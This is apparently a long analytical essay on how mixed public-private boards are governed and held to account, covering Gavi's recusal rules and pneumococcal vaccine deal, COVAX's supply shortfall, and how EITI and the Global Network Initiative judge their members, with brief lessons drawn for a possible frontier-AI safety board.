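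Public bodies on Gavi's board recuse themselves about as often as companies do. Whether they should was once disputed. WHO's legal counsel wrote in 2009 that international organisations were reluctant to treat the pursuit of their mandates as a corporate interest, and that many of their officials thought only someone who could make a profit could have a conflict of interest. Gavi's present rule, which covers public bodies too, is better, because an agency whose staff depend on Gavi's grants also has a reason to want larger ones.

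The board sometimes follows its procedure loosely. In July 2025, after the discussion of partner funding, several recused members asked to speak to say they supported the proposal. The guidance gives recused members their chance to speak before the discussion.

The scope of a recusal can also be narrow. In December the board decided how to divide a shrinking vaccine budget among countries. According to the minutes, the manufacturers recused themselves only from the part about the list of guaranteed vaccines. Another part limited Gavi's support for malaria vaccination to 70 per cent of the areas with moderate or high transmission. Bharat Biotech, whose executive then held the seat for developing-country manufacturers, is taking over production of GSK's malaria vaccine. This shows that a company can have a stake in parts of a decision that its recusal does not cover, although the limit was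 bad for sales and so is no sign that manufacturers got their way.

The largest gap is in discussions of strategy. At the same meeting, the board discussed how Gavi should influence vaccine markets over the next five years, including how to weigh low prices against reliable supply. Nobody had to step aside, because there was no vote. Industry representatives asked Gavi to take account of rising costs, preserve incentives for innovation and consult them closely about suppliers that might leave the market. This may be sensible advice, but it came from sellers telling their customer how to bargain with them.

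The record contains little about other important discussions. In July 2025 the board held a private two-day retreat to cut its plans to fit its income, then approved amended decisions at the formal meeting. The minutes give the results but not the arguments behind them.

Recusal suits Gavi because each decision affects only some of its members. It would work less well on a board that set safety limits for frontier AI, because the members from AI companies would have an interest in almost every item. The board would have to either let them vote on their own limits or bar them from almost every vote.

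### The promise to buy pneumococcal vaccine

Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year in the 2000s, mostly in poor countries. A vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, but companies had little reason to build factories for customers who might never be able to pay. Once a factory exists, a dominant buyer can also push the price down towards the cost of production, and a company that expects this will build a smaller factory or none.

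An advance market commitment tries to solve both problems by promising the money first. Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation together put up $1.5 billion, and the scheme started in 2009. Under the terms Klabbers describes, a company signed a ten-year contract to supply a vaccine that met set criteria at no more than $3.50 a dose. For roughly the first fifth of those doses, it received another $3.50 each, doubling its revenue while it recovered the cost of its plant. WHO checked the vaccines, UNICEF bought them, and the World Bank held the donors' money and guaranteed their pledges.

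At a top-up of $3.50 a dose, the $1.5 billion subsidy would cover about 430 million doses. If those are a fifth of the total, the contracts would cover some 2.1 billion doses, for which companies could charge up to $7.5 billion in addition to the subsidy. A company charging the maximum would receive an average of about $4.20 a dose over the life of a contract. The price ceiling therefore mattered much more to the total bill than the subsidy did.

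Donors, Gavi and the World Bank worked out the terms between 2006 and 2008. They consulted vaccine companies and took advice from a group of economists including Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder. GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010, each for 30 million doses a year. They were the only sellers for most of the next decade, and their prices fell slowly to around $3 a dose. In 2020 the Serum Institute of India began supplying a new vaccine at $2 a dose. A three-dose course now cost $6 from the cheapest supplier, compared with up to $10.50 under the original ceiling, excluding the subsidy.

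### A fair price or a gift to the sellers

Donald Light, a Princeton professor and one of the sharpest critics, said in 2011 that Gavi was supplying vaccines "in ways that are not self-sustaining and at prices that are unaffordable". Critics also pointed out that GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished developing their vaccines when the scheme began, so the subsidy could hardly have prompted the research. MSF later campaigned for a price of $5 per child, or about $1.67 a dose, which is lower than even Serum's price.

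Light and MSF were right about the research. A 2015 evaluation that Gavi commissioned from the Boston Consulting Group found that the scheme had increased supply and sped up the vaccine's introduction, but had little effect on the development of the first two products.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder defended the scheme in 2020 on different grounds. They argued that the main task with a nearly finished vaccine is to get companies to build enough capacity, and that the commitment did this by tying the subsidy to a promise of supply. By then more than 150 million children had received the pneumococcal vaccine, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They also compared it with a vaccine that had no such commitment, the one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In the countries Gavi supports, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years sooner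 than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine.

This evidence is useful, but it doesn't settle the question of price. The vaccine saved those lives, and Gavi might have saved many of them with an ordinary contract on better terms. The comparison with rotavirus addresses this more directly, but the two vaccines also differed in their makers, their supply problems and when they were introduced. The three economists had also helped design the scheme, so they were not neutral judges of it.

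Serum's price is the critics' best evidence because it shows that a company could supply a pneumococcal vaccine for far less than $3.50, though not that anyone could have done so in 2010. Serum had ten more years to develop its product, lower costs in India and support from the Gates Foundation, and it drew on the same subsidy. An outsider can't tell whether GSK and Pfizer were overpaid without knowing their production costs, which the companies did not disclose.

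The scheme does not count as capture under the test used for the other boards. It clearly benefited the companies, but it also served Gavi's stated purpose of getting vaccines to people in the poorest countries, and nobody has traced the price ceiling to the manufacturers' seats on the board. The manufacturers had an advantage because only two of them could supply the product and only they knew what it cost to make, and they would have had that advantage without board seats.

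At most, the evidence shows that donors quickly bought something valuable at a price they could not check, so the bargain may not have been fair.

Gavi's other purchases also count against the idea that manufacturers controlled it. For its first ten years it mostly relied on pooling countries' orders, and prices fell less than it had hoped. Vaccine makers were among those who told Gavi it could have done much more. It then began to bargain harder. In 2012, new contracts with two makers of rotavirus vaccine cut the price by two thirds, partly because UNICEF paid for some of the supply in advance. A year later, an Indian company agreed to supply a five-in-one childhood vaccine for $1.19, compared with an average of $2.17 the year before, in return for a guaranteed volume of orders. A board controlled by the sellers would have had little reason to approve this. COVAX later used a funding model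 similar to the pneumococcal scheme's for Covid-19 vaccines, as Nunes (2025) notes in *I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised*.

### The Gates Foundation

The Gates Foundation has one vote out of 27, the same as Bio Farma's constituency, but it has much more influence. It offered 750 million dollars before Gavi existed and invited the future partners to a "proto-board" in July 1999. By June 2022 it had committed 4.1 billion dollars. Its seat is permanent, whereas foundations on the Global Fund's board have to agree on who fills theirs.

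The foundation also has several roles in the same market. It helped pay for the pneumococcal commitment and funded technical support that helped the Indian maker of the five-in-one vaccine enter the market. It gives large sums to WHO, which sets the quality standards that every vaccine UNICEF buys for Gavi must meet. A foundation representative sits on both the Governance Committee and the committee for market-sensitive decisions.

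Klabbers argues that the board seat makes this power easier to see and to resist. Other members can hear the foundation's views and disagree with them, which is harder when a private donor makes a grant directly to WHO for a purpose it has chosen. This is a reasonable defence of the seat, but the public benefits less because the minutes it can read don't identify which remarks came from the foundation.

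The conflict rules hardly cover this kind of influence. They are designed for members whose organisations might gain from a decision, whereas the foundation mostly gives money to Gavi. It did not recuse itself from any of the five decisions in the table. Its influence is a problem of accountability rather than capture in the usual sense. The foundation has no voters, customers or shareholders, and Gavi neither regulates it nor buys from it. Everyone on the board knows that Gavi would struggle to replace the money if the foundation reduced its support.

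A government can use the same leverage more openly. In December 2025 a board member warned that the United States would suspend its funding unless Gavi changed its range of vaccines. The objection was to thimerosal, a preservative that lets health workers draw many doses from one vial. The chair of the Programme and Policy Committee replied that current evidence supports its safety. By July 2026 the United States was no longer on the list of board members. The funding threat is the clearest attempt to change Gavi's choice of products recorded in the minutes of the two 2025 meetings.

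### Good marks, unclear accountability

MOPAN, a network of 22 mostly donor governments that assesses international organisations, examined Gavi's record from 2017 to 2023. Its report, *Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2024), rated Gavi satisfactory on all 12 main indicators, some only narrowly, and judged it good value for money. But the report said Gavi's approach to accountability "remains unclear", and it found gaps in how Gavi evaluates its own work and slow progress on some weaknesses that MOPAN had raised in 2016.

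These marks rate the organisation as a whole, so they are weak evidence about whether manufacturers influence the board. Many MOPAN members also fund Gavi, and several have sat on its board. They therefore have good reason to want an honest assessment, but they may also be somewhat reluctant to find that they have governed badly.

Swiss law provides a more independent check. Gavi is a Swiss foundation, so a federal authority must approve any change to its statutes. Until 2020 Gavi also needed prior approval for its by-laws. Gavi's *Revision of Statutes and Introduction of Operating Procedures* (2020) proposed replacing the by-laws with procedures that the board could change more easily, and explained that Swiss foundations don't normally need prior approval for such rules. The authority can ensure that Gavi follows its statutes, but judging whether the board paid too much for a vaccine is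 not its role.

The board also evaluates itself, most recently in 2023. In July 2025, the Governance Committee reported that the follow-up included work to strengthen the position of the countries that receive vaccines. These countries have five seats but have asked for more representation on the board and leading roles on its committees. One proposal was to group them by circumstances such as conflict or income, rather than mainly by region.

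In 2025 the committee also began work on a code of conduct for board and committee members, background checks on nominees, and a way to remove people who break the rules. It wanted the board to have clear authority over the separate bodies that had formed around particular funds. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, became chair in January 2026.

Gavi is making these changes with less money than it planned for. It asked donors for 11.9 billion dollars for 2026 to 2030, but by the end of 2025 it was budgeting for 10 billion, and signed agreements covered only 2.9 billion of that. The board cut the secretariat's operating budget from 166 million dollars in 2026 to 138 million in 2027. A smaller staff may find it harder to check suppliers' claims about their costs. Gavi is also struggling with routine openness. It was already missing its target of circulating minutes within 30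 working days, and the board did not approve the minutes of its July 2025 meeting until 19 November.

A new evaluation may go further. According to Gavi's *Governance Committee meeting Minutes* (2026), members debated in March whether the evaluation should aim to improve the existing board or consider a completely different model. They also asked to see what had become of the previous evaluation's recommendations. The committee will oversee the work. One of its 13 members is Julie Hamra of Pfizer, the alternate for the industrialised countries' manufacturers, so a supplier will help supervise a review that could question whether suppliers should keep their seats.

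## COVAX: a partnership that rich states and suppliers could bypass

Recusal only helps when the board makes the important decisions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many decisions about who got vaccines were made outside the board of COVAX, a partnership that Gavi helped to lead. COVAX aimed to buy vaccines for the whole world and share them fairly. It delivered less than half of the two billion doses it had planned for 2021, mainly because rich states bought directly from manufacturers and because India, the home of its largest supplier, halted exports. Vaccine makers had some influence inside COVAX, but a board without them would have faced much the same shortage.

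### A partnership without its own board

In April 2020 international agencies, governments and foundations launched the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-A) to speed up the development and fair distribution of tests, treatments and vaccines. COVAX was its vaccine arm. WHO, Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds research on vaccines against new diseases, led COVAX from the start, and UNICEF formally joined them in 2021. Gavi ran the purchasing scheme, called the COVAX Facility, and signed the contracts with manufacturers.

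The Facility had 193 participants. Richer participants paid for their own doses, and donors paid for the doses of 92 poorer countries through a fund called the COVAX Advance Market Commitment (AMC). The fund mostly served to raise money. Despite its name, it offered manufacturers no market-wide guarantee like the one in the pneumococcal scheme.

COVAX had no board of its own, so Gavi's board and committees governed the Facility. Gavi's board commissioned an evaluation, *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which counted 18 new bodies for COVAX and at least nine older ones that took on extra work for it. Together, these bodies had more than 550 members.

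| Group | Main places in COVAX and ACT-A | Power there |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer countries | Gavi's board; AMC Engagement Group | Votes on the board; the group mostly exchanged information |
| Richer participants | Shareholders Council | No formal say in board decisions |
| Donor governments | Gavi's board; AMC Investors Group; ACT-A's Facilitation Council | Votes on the board; the Investors Group could also hold the staff to account |
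| Foundations | Gates Foundation on Gavi's board and the Facilitation Council; Wellcome Trust as a co-leader elsewhere in ACT-A | One vote on the board, and a say in how ACT-A's other arms worked |
| Vaccine makers | Two seats on Gavi's board; talks with staff during the early design | Votes on the board, except when recused |
| NGOs | One seat on Gavi's board; the Facilitation Council; later, working groups | One vote on the board; otherwise advice |

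The new bodies advised the Facility's staff and had no direct access to Gavi's board. Similarly, ACT-A's Facilitation Council, which Norway and South Africa chaired from September 2020, could only advise. Erdem Türkelli and De Falco (2025) point out in *Human Rights Accountability in Global Health Multi-Stakeholder Partnerships* that each agency answered to its own board and nobody answered for ACT-A as a whole.

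### Two billion doses planned, one billion delivered

COVAX planned to pool the buying power of some 190 countries and order many different vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Each country would get enough for the most vulnerable 20 per cent of its people before any country got more. COVAX's designers knew that rich countries would also buy for themselves, but hoped many would join as insurance in case the vaccines they had chosen failed. By the time the design was final, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia had indicated that they would not buy through COVAX.

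By August 2020 the United States had contracts with at least six developers for 800 million doses, provided the vaccines worked, and by March 2021 it had secured at least 1.2 billion. Britain ordered more than five doses for every resident. At the end of 2020 COVAX had two binding contracts, for 200 million doses from the Serum Institute of India and 170 million from AstraZeneca.

This slow start is usually blamed on a shortage of cash, but Cooper and colleagues were not convinced that the shortage made much difference. Donors had pledged $2.4 billion by December 2020, of which only $400 million had arrived. Gavi's rules required it to have the money before signing a binding contract, and its audit and finance committee at first refused to let it use core funds until the pledges arrived. However, some senior insiders told Cooper and colleagues that no finished deal ever had to wait for money,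 and the large agreements with Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson came months after COVAX had plenty of it.

COVAX therefore depended on Serum for 64 per cent of the doses it had secured for the first five months of 2021. The choice was reasonable because Serum was the world's largest vaccine maker, had supplied Gavi for years and charged 3 dollars a dose. Gavi also paid Serum 300 million dollars in advance, using finance from the Gates Foundation, to build extra capacity for poorer countries.

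The first deliveries reached India in January 2021 and Ghana on 24 February, within about three months of the first vaccinations in rich countries. Poor countries had typically waited years for new vaccines. Forty-two days after the Ghana delivery, COVAX had shipped 38 million doses to 100 countries. Then, in April, India entered a deadly second wave of infections and its government halted vaccine exports. Serum's expanded factories now supplied India, which eventually administered more than 1.5 billion doses of the company's Covid-19 vaccines.

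Between May and July Gavi signed contracts with six more companies, but some delivered late and others still lacked WHO authorisation for their vaccines. Much of the replacement supply came from governments that had bought outside COVAX and now had more than they needed. The United States also arranged 500 million Pfizer doses for COVAX in June and another 500 million in September. Donations made up about half of what COVAX delivered that year.

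By the end of 2021, COVAX had delivered just under a billion doses to 144 countries. The 92 poorer countries and other participants in the donor-funded scheme received 833 million, fairly close to their separate target of 950 million, but most of these doses arrived late in the year. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’* puts the total at 1.72 billion by 15 September 2022. Itad, the consultancy that did the evaluation for Gavi, puts the final figure at almost two billion doses to 146 countries when COVAX closed in 2023. The vaccine shortage had turned into a surplus long before then.

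COVAX still mattered a great deal to the poorest countries, which were the least able to wait for vaccines. It supplied 79 per cent of the vaccine that low-income participants received in 2021, compared with 1.3 per cent for high-income participants.

### Who decided what

The decisions that did most to cause the shortage came from outside COVAX. National governments signed their own contracts, India's government stopped vaccine exports, and manufacturers decided whose orders to fill first.

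Gavi and its partners made choices that left COVAX more exposed. They relied on one supplier in one country, although some people had warned that the country might ban exports. They also made no plans for donated doses, because Gavi had long disapproved of donations and poor countries had received only leftover doses in the 2009 flu pandemic. When donations became essential, staff had to invent three-way agreements between donor, manufacturer and Gavi, and some doses arrived close to expiry. Donor governments often reserved their doses for particular regions, which made it harder to allocate vaccine by need.

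The low prices COVAX obtained may also have delayed its deliveries. It paid an estimated 6.75 dollars for a Pfizer dose, while high-income countries paid 20.85 on average. Doses were scarce, and each one sold to COVAX instead of a high-income country earned Pfizer about 14 dollars less on average. Many people told Cooper and colleagues that manufacturers had put COVAX behind richer buyers. No company admitted this, and the evaluators had no decisive proof, since production problems and missing liability agreements also caused delays.

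Most of COVAX's contracts had no enforceable delivery dates, so Gavi could do little when doses came late. The European Union took AstraZeneca to court over its deliveries, but COVAX probably lacked the bargaining power to get stricter contracts. Gavi could have complained in public but mostly kept quiet until late 2021, partly because of confidentiality agreements and partly because it needed the goodwill of the companies and governments it would have criticized.

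A party that can leave also has more power over the rules for those who stay. Britain pushed COVAX to admit richer countries as paying participants, and then to let them choose which vaccines to take. Letting them choose persuaded several influential donors to take part. Some self-financing countries could order enough doses for half their population, while the basic plan gave each country enough for a fifth. In September 2021, partly because of bad publicity, COVAX expressly limited how many doses high-income countries could receive.

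### What the evaluators found

Cooper and colleagues covered March 2020 to December 2021. They reviewed documents, ran surveys and interviewed people involved, including 57 in Brazil, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, India, Senegal and Vietnam. They graded the strength of the evidence behind each finding. Few representatives of the 92 poorer countries responded, which is a real weakness in a study of whether those countries had a say.

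A small group, with heavy involvement from donors and companies in rich countries, designed COVAX. Gavi's staff made many design decisions without the board, and evaluators could not tell who had made others. Poorer countries had little part in the original design. They got their own forum in mid-2020, but as many as 400 people joined its calls, so few could speak. NGOs were largely absent at first, and for about a year COVAX relied mainly on the civil society representatives on Gavi's board.

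In February 2021 civil society representatives complained to ACT-A's leaders that some countries were learning from press announcements how many doses they would get. Later that year Strive Masiyiwa, who led the African Union's vaccine purchasing team, accused COVAX of misleading African countries about what it could obtain for them. Frustrated governments looked for other suppliers, and COVAX's buying power shrank further.

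The chairs of the Facilitation Council commissioned a separate evaluation of ACT-A, which ran from July to October 2022. Six other countries and four civil society representatives oversaw it, according to WHO's *External Evaluation of the Access To COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-A)* (2022). The evaluators interviewed more than 100 people, surveyed others and reviewed documents. Respondents gave COVAX 7.5 out of 10 for improving access to vaccines in the 92 countries, the highest score in the survey. But almost two thirds thought nobody should copy ACT-A's way of working, and the evaluators concluded that its emphasis on speed and on existing agencies had "compromised accountability and transparency".

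A third evaluation, RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), examined the purchasing scheme in 2022 and 2023 and vaccine delivery from 2020 onwards. It drew on more than 60 interviews, six country studies and a survey of 133 people in 62 countries. RTI International also blamed the early shortage mainly on dependence on one supplier. This confirmation is only partly independent, because Itad helped with the evaluation and Cooper was deputy team leader.

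Unclear responsibility made accountability worse. Gavi normally pays WHO and UNICEF for agreed tasks and checks the results. In COVAX they also shared leadership with Gavi, which made it harder for Gavi's staff to supervise the work and for the board to supervise the staff. Most of the supply contracts had no enforceable dates, and contracts between Gavi and a manufacturer gave the people waiting for vaccine no way to complain. It is therefore hard to accept what some people in the private sector told Nunes, that contracts already ensured accountability.

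### Was informality the price of speed?

The best-known academic criticism of COVAX is *COVAX and the rise of the 'super public private partnership'* (2021), by Katerini Storeng, Antoine de Bengy Puyvallée and Felix Stein. It describes a partnership made of other partnerships, nested like Russian dolls. Gavi, already a partnership, became one part of COVAX, which was itself one part of ACT-A. Each layer made it harder to see who was responsible. *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance* disputes that the pandemic produced this form, since earlier examples exist, but their existence does not make the form easier to hold to account.

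Their other main objection is that COVAX did not share decision-making power or the knowledge needed to make vaccines. *COVAX and the many meanings of sharing* (Storeng, Stein and de Bengy Puyvallée, 2021) argues that talk of sharing vaccines hid this. Cooper and colleagues support the point about decision-making power. They also confirm that COVAX did little to spread production technology, but doubt that it could have forced companies to do more.

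De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng also wrote that donor governments and the drug industry dominated the boards of COVAX's member organisations. For Gavi, this overstates the industry's formal power, since manufacturers have two of the 27 votes. Gavi's staff seem to have had more influence than the companies. In *From stockpiles to COVAX*, De Bengy Puyvallée (2024) found that Gavi's secretariat set the agenda, wrote the proposals and built support for them, while the board took a more distant role.

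COVAX's staff replied that an emergency left no time for wide consultation. An internal review in October 2021 likewise treated weak accountability as a trade-off for a rapid response. This is a good defence of COVAX's first months. Staff expected the pandemic to last about a year, and they built a purchasing scheme for most of the world in a few months. If they had negotiated the design with every government first, the early deliveries to Ghana and other countries might well have come later.

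The defence is weaker for 2021. Telling a health ministry how many doses to expect would not have slowed a shipment. Informality also didn't keep the organisation simple. COVAX ended up with 18 new bodies and confusion about what several of them were for. Designing COVAX so quickly may also have made the shortage worse. Cooper and colleagues think the small number of people who designed it probably contributed to overly optimistic assumptions about how rich countries would behave, assumptions that African or Latin American officials might have questioned.

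### Why this was mostly not capture

When powerful parties bypass a board, its decisions may be fair but have little effect, whereas capture changes the decisions themselves. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would have happened if the companies had lost their seats. Without companies on COVAX's board, the United States would still have bought its 1.2 billion doses and India would still have blocked vaccine exports.

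Legal liability is the clearest exception. Manufacturers wanted protection from claims over side effects, and COVAX agreed to terms that passed this risk to governments. COVAX had also reserved 5 per cent of its donor-funded doses for refugees and others whom national programmes might miss. Aid agencies could not take on the legal risk, and manufacturers were slow to waive their demand. This helped to keep doses from some of the people COVAX most wanted to reach. The concession benefited the companies and worked against COVAX's purpose, and the evaluators could trace it to the companies' demand. It is closer to capture than Gavi's pneumococcal deal, though one concession does not establish a steady pattern. As in that deal, the companies did not need board seats to get the terms they wanted.

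Bypass and capture also need different remedies. Recusal, published votes and independent members can protect a board from capture, but they give it no power over a government or company that deals elsewhere. To gain that power, a purchasing body needs money ready before the crisis, contracts that oblige suppliers to show where each customer stands in the queue, and production in more than one country. Brazil, for example, obtained 55 per cent of its doses in 2021 through agreements with AstraZeneca and Sinovac to make their vaccines locally, and only 3 per cent through COVAX. But it already had capable vaccine institutes, and its government spent about 350 million dollars on the AstraZeneca agreement.

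The same weakness is likely wherever a few firms control something scarce that governments consider vital, which may be true of frontier AI. A company with a leading model could accept a board's limits while they are easy to meet, then make a separate deal with its own government when they become burdensome. The board would expect this and might soften its limits to stop the company from leaving, much as COVAX gave richer countries better terms.

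The ACT-A evaluators suggested that a future vaccine scheme might do better to focus on the lowest-income countries, which have few other ways to buy vaccines. A purchasing body can still do useful work with a narrower membership, but a safety board for frontier AI could not, because the companies most able to opt out would be the ones whose models it most needed to limit.

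## Two boards that judge their own members: extractive industries and internet companies

The health boards mainly decide how to spend money. A safety board for frontier AI would also have to decide whether its own members had broken its rules. Two older mixed boards already do similar work. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) checks whether governments publish what they earn from oil, gas and mining. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) checks how internet and telecoms companies respond when governments demand users' data or want material taken down. EITI has suspended several states but is much gentler with companies. GNI does judge companies, but its board never publicly failed one in its first four rounds of assessment.

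### Who votes at EITI

EITI grew out of a campaign in the early 2000s to make oil and mining companies publish what they paid to governments. More than 50 states now take part as "implementing countries", which promise to publish information about their own extractive industries. "Supporting countries", most of them rich, give money and political backing but make no such promise.

EITI's articles of association, updated in June 2023, provide for 21 board members: a chair, nine from countries, six from companies and five from civil society (EITI, 2023). At most three of the nine may represent supporting countries, so implementing countries normally have six seats. EITI divides its companies into oil and gas, mining and metals, and financial institutions. Any supporting company may ask to observe board and committee meetings. A members' meeting, held at least every three years, elects the board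 from the constituencies' nominees.

EITI says its board decides by consensus. If consensus fails, a motion needs 13 votes, including a third of the votes in each constituency and a third of those from implementing countries. On a full board, any nine members can block a motion, as can five of the six company members or four of the five civil society members. The threshold stays at 13 however many members attend, so at the quorum of 14, two dissenters could block a motion unless absent members had sent proxies.

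Board members may not vote on matters in which they are "directly and personally interested", or where something else could damage confidence in their impartiality. A member's alternate may still vote, even if the whole constituency shares the interest.

### How EITI checks a country

EITI calls its check "validation". It mostly examines work done inside the country, where a national group of officials, companies and NGOs oversees the publication of licences, contracts, production figures and payments.

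When a validation falls due, the national group assembles its documents and describes what it has done. EITI's secretariat reviews these, invites comments from the public and interviews people from all three sides. It then sends the national group a draft assessment, considers the group's response and passes a final version to a board committee. The committee makes a recommendation and the full board decides.

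Since 2021 the board has scored countries out of 100 on stakeholder engagement, transparency, and outcomes and impact. It also lists corrective actions and sets a date for the next validation. A very low score can lead to suspension, and continued failure can lead to delisting, though a country can appeal.

In EITI's early years, the national group chose its own validator from an approved list, and the country paid. The international body began choosing validators in 2013, and its secretariat later took over most of the assessment as well. This removed an obvious reason for a validator to please the country under review. It also made the secretariat powerful, since board members who have never visited a country depend on what the staff write about it.

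### Azerbaijan leaves and the United States changes category

Azerbaijan was one of EITI's early successes and in 2009 became the first country to pass validation. From 2014 its government froze NGOs' bank accounts, prosecuted activists and made foreign grants very hard to receive. Local groups could no longer do their share of the checking. EITI's board downgraded the country in April 2015 and gave it more time to relax the restrictions. The board suspended Azerbaijan in March 2017, and the government withdrew the next day.

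Azerbaijan's suspension is good evidence that a mixed board can act against a member with valuable oil and gas, even when the member is still publishing its figures. But the board took about two years to act, and the suspension did more to protect the meaning of EITI membership than to change Azerbaijan. The country's NGOs gained little, and its access to international finance continued. That October, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development agreed to lend 500 million dollars for a pipeline carrying Azerbaijani gas.

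Other suspensions have followed coups, as in Myanmar in 2021. Niger withdrew in 2017 after a suspension but returned three years later. A government that wants EITI's approval, perhaps to reassure lenders or investors, has a reason to come back.

The United States had an easier exit. It became an implementing country in 2014 and gave up that status in November 2017, before going through validation. Devex's *Developing countries call for EITI reform after US exit* reports that the American government blamed "legal obstacles" and remained one of 16 supporting countries. Many people then asked whether the United States, ExxonMobil and Chevron should keep their seats on the board.

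They had good reason to ask, because earlier in 2017 Congress had cancelled a rule that would have made oil and mining companies listed in the United States publish their payments to governments. Both companies belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, which had fought such a rule for years. The two companies could therefore help govern a transparency body while their trade association resisted mandatory transparency in the United States.

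EITI's present articles still allow much of this. If an implementing state withdraws, the countries must replace the board member who represents it. The rule doesn't cover a state that sits on the board as a supporter, or companies from that state. A government can therefore give up its duty to publish and still have some say over how others carry out theirs.

### More disclosure, uncertain effects on corruption

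EITI has clearly made more information public. In 2011 Scanteam, a Norwegian consultancy that evaluated it, found progress on transparency but little sign of wider effects on society. EITI's supporters have since made audits under Nigeria's version of the scheme their favourite example. Those audits exposed billions of dollars that companies and the state oil company owed to the treasury, but did not ensure that the debts were paid.

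Studies disagree about whether the EITI limits corruption. Benjamin Sovacool and three colleagues (2016) found that, on most measures of governance and development, the first 16 countries to pass validation did no better afterward than before, and no better than other countries. Elissaios Papyrakis, Matthias Rieger and Emma Gilberthorpe (2017) found that EITI membership offered some protection against the corruption that tends to grow in mineral-rich countries.

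Both results are hard to interpret because governments choose whether to join, and those already planning reforms may be more likely to do so. Measures of corruption also rely heavily on people's perceptions, which could worsen as more scandals are published. The evidence for better disclosure is much stronger than the evidence for less corruption. A board that judges AI companies could likewise get them to publish safety reports without making any model safer.

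EITI has responded to its critics by replacing its pass-or-fail verdict with graded results, adding a score for impact, and, in 2023, putting more about corruption into its standard. Its claim about what transparency achieves remains careful. According to the articles, stronger transparency "can reduce corruption", which is hard to dispute or test.

### States can be suspended, companies rarely face a penalty

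On paper, the board can expel any member or publicly condemn the conduct of the company, state or NGO that the member represents. Either step requires a serious breach of the articles or conduct seriously contrary to EITI's principles, and the member can appeal to the members' meeting.

In practice only implementing countries go through validation. When the board suspends one, its representative loses the board seat during the suspension, and the board may end the membership after a year. Companies face a separate assessment against a list of expectations. The main consequence, under EITI (2023), is that the company constituency first considers candidates from companies that fully meet the expectations. A new supporter that falls short can still be a candidate if it has a plan to fix the gaps.

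So the penalty for a company is a lower place in the queue for a board seat, and other companies manage the queue. Firms that want a seat have some reason to improve, but the rest have very little. A company that refuses to report its payments in an implementing country can even lower that country's validation score while keeping its own membership.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that states made the central promise to publish, and companies joined to support it. Still, EITI's record of suspensions is evidence that companies, NGOs and governments can together discipline a state, but it is little evidence of whether such a board would discipline a company.

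### The seats at the Global Network Initiative

Companies, NGOs, investors and academics founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 in response to scandals over Yahoo and Google in China. Yahoo had given the Chinese government data about the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. GNI's founders agreed on principles for protecting privacy and free expression. Governments have no seats because much of GNI's work concerns how to resist them.

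The Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter*, last revised in April 2024, provides for a board of up to 13 members: six from companies, three from NGOs, two from academia, one from investors and an independent chair. Important decisions need the support of two thirds of the full board and at least half of each constituency. These include whether a company complies with the principles and whether to place it under special review or expel it.

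| Group | Seats at EITI | Votes that can block alone | Seats at GNI | Votes that can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| NGOs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| States | 9 | 7, or 5 of the 6 implementing states | None | – |
| Academics | None | – | 2 | 2 |
| Investors | Within the companies' seats | – | 1 | 1 |
| Chair | 1 | None | 1 | None |
| Any mixture of members | 21 | 9 | 13 | 5 |

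The table applies when every seat is filled and nobody steps aside. GNI's single investor can block any important decision, because half of a one-member group rounds up to one. Four companies can also block the expulsion of another company. If the company under review steps aside and no alternate takes its place, three of the other five can block it.

*Filling the governance gap*, a 2016 comparison of such bodies, singled out the Global Network Initiative (GNI) for giving half of its board seats to business, whereas most gave each group an equal share. The independent chair brings the companies' share slightly below half. But if a seat is empty, the charter divides its vote among the constituency's other members, so companies lose no voting power by leaving a seat unfilled. In early 2026, GNI's *Board of Directors* listed representatives of five companies: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia and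 Orange. GNI assessed two of them in 2025 and two more in 2026.

### How a company is assessed, and who pays

A new company reports on itself after a year of membership. An outside assessor then examines it every two or three years. The assessor reviews the company's policies and usually eight case studies, at least four of which should concern specific government demands.

The company chooses its assessor from a pool that the Global Network Initiative (GNI) has accredited, and negotiates the fee directly. The *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) also lets the company write the first draft of most answers and case studies, which the assessor then verifies. Only certain parts, such as comments and recommendations, must come from the assessor.

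The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* describes some protections, including a gifts policy, a disclosure form and a rule limiting pay to customary fees. For 12 months after an assessment, the assessor may not take a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it. Any GNI member can raise a concern about an assessor's independence, and the board then decides. These protections don't change the basic incentive, because an assessor who wants to work for GNI's companies again has to win the next contract from one of them. EITI stopped letting countries choose their validators, and people designing audits for AI companies now face the same problem.

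Choosing the cases involves more people. Members from outside the companies suggest cases in writing and discuss them with the company and the assessor. The company and the assessor make the final choice, but the assessor must list each rejected suggestion in the report and explain why it was rejected. This is one of the better parts of the procedure, because people allowed to read the report can see which awkward subjects were raised but left out of the assessment.

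The company sees the draft twice before GNI does and can correct mistakes, suggest revisions and remove confidential information. A law firm then checks the report for antitrust problems, since competitors will read it. After that, a task force from GNI's Accountability Committee meets the company and the assessor and proposes a verdict. The board makes the final decision.

### What the assessor may not see

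A company may withhold information because the law forbids disclosure or because its lawyers' advice is privileged. It may also withhold information to protect users' privacy, honour a contract or guard its competitive position. It must tell the assessor as specifically as it can what kind of limits apply. The assessor must say in the report whether the information was sufficient and identify any gap that seriously affected the assessment.

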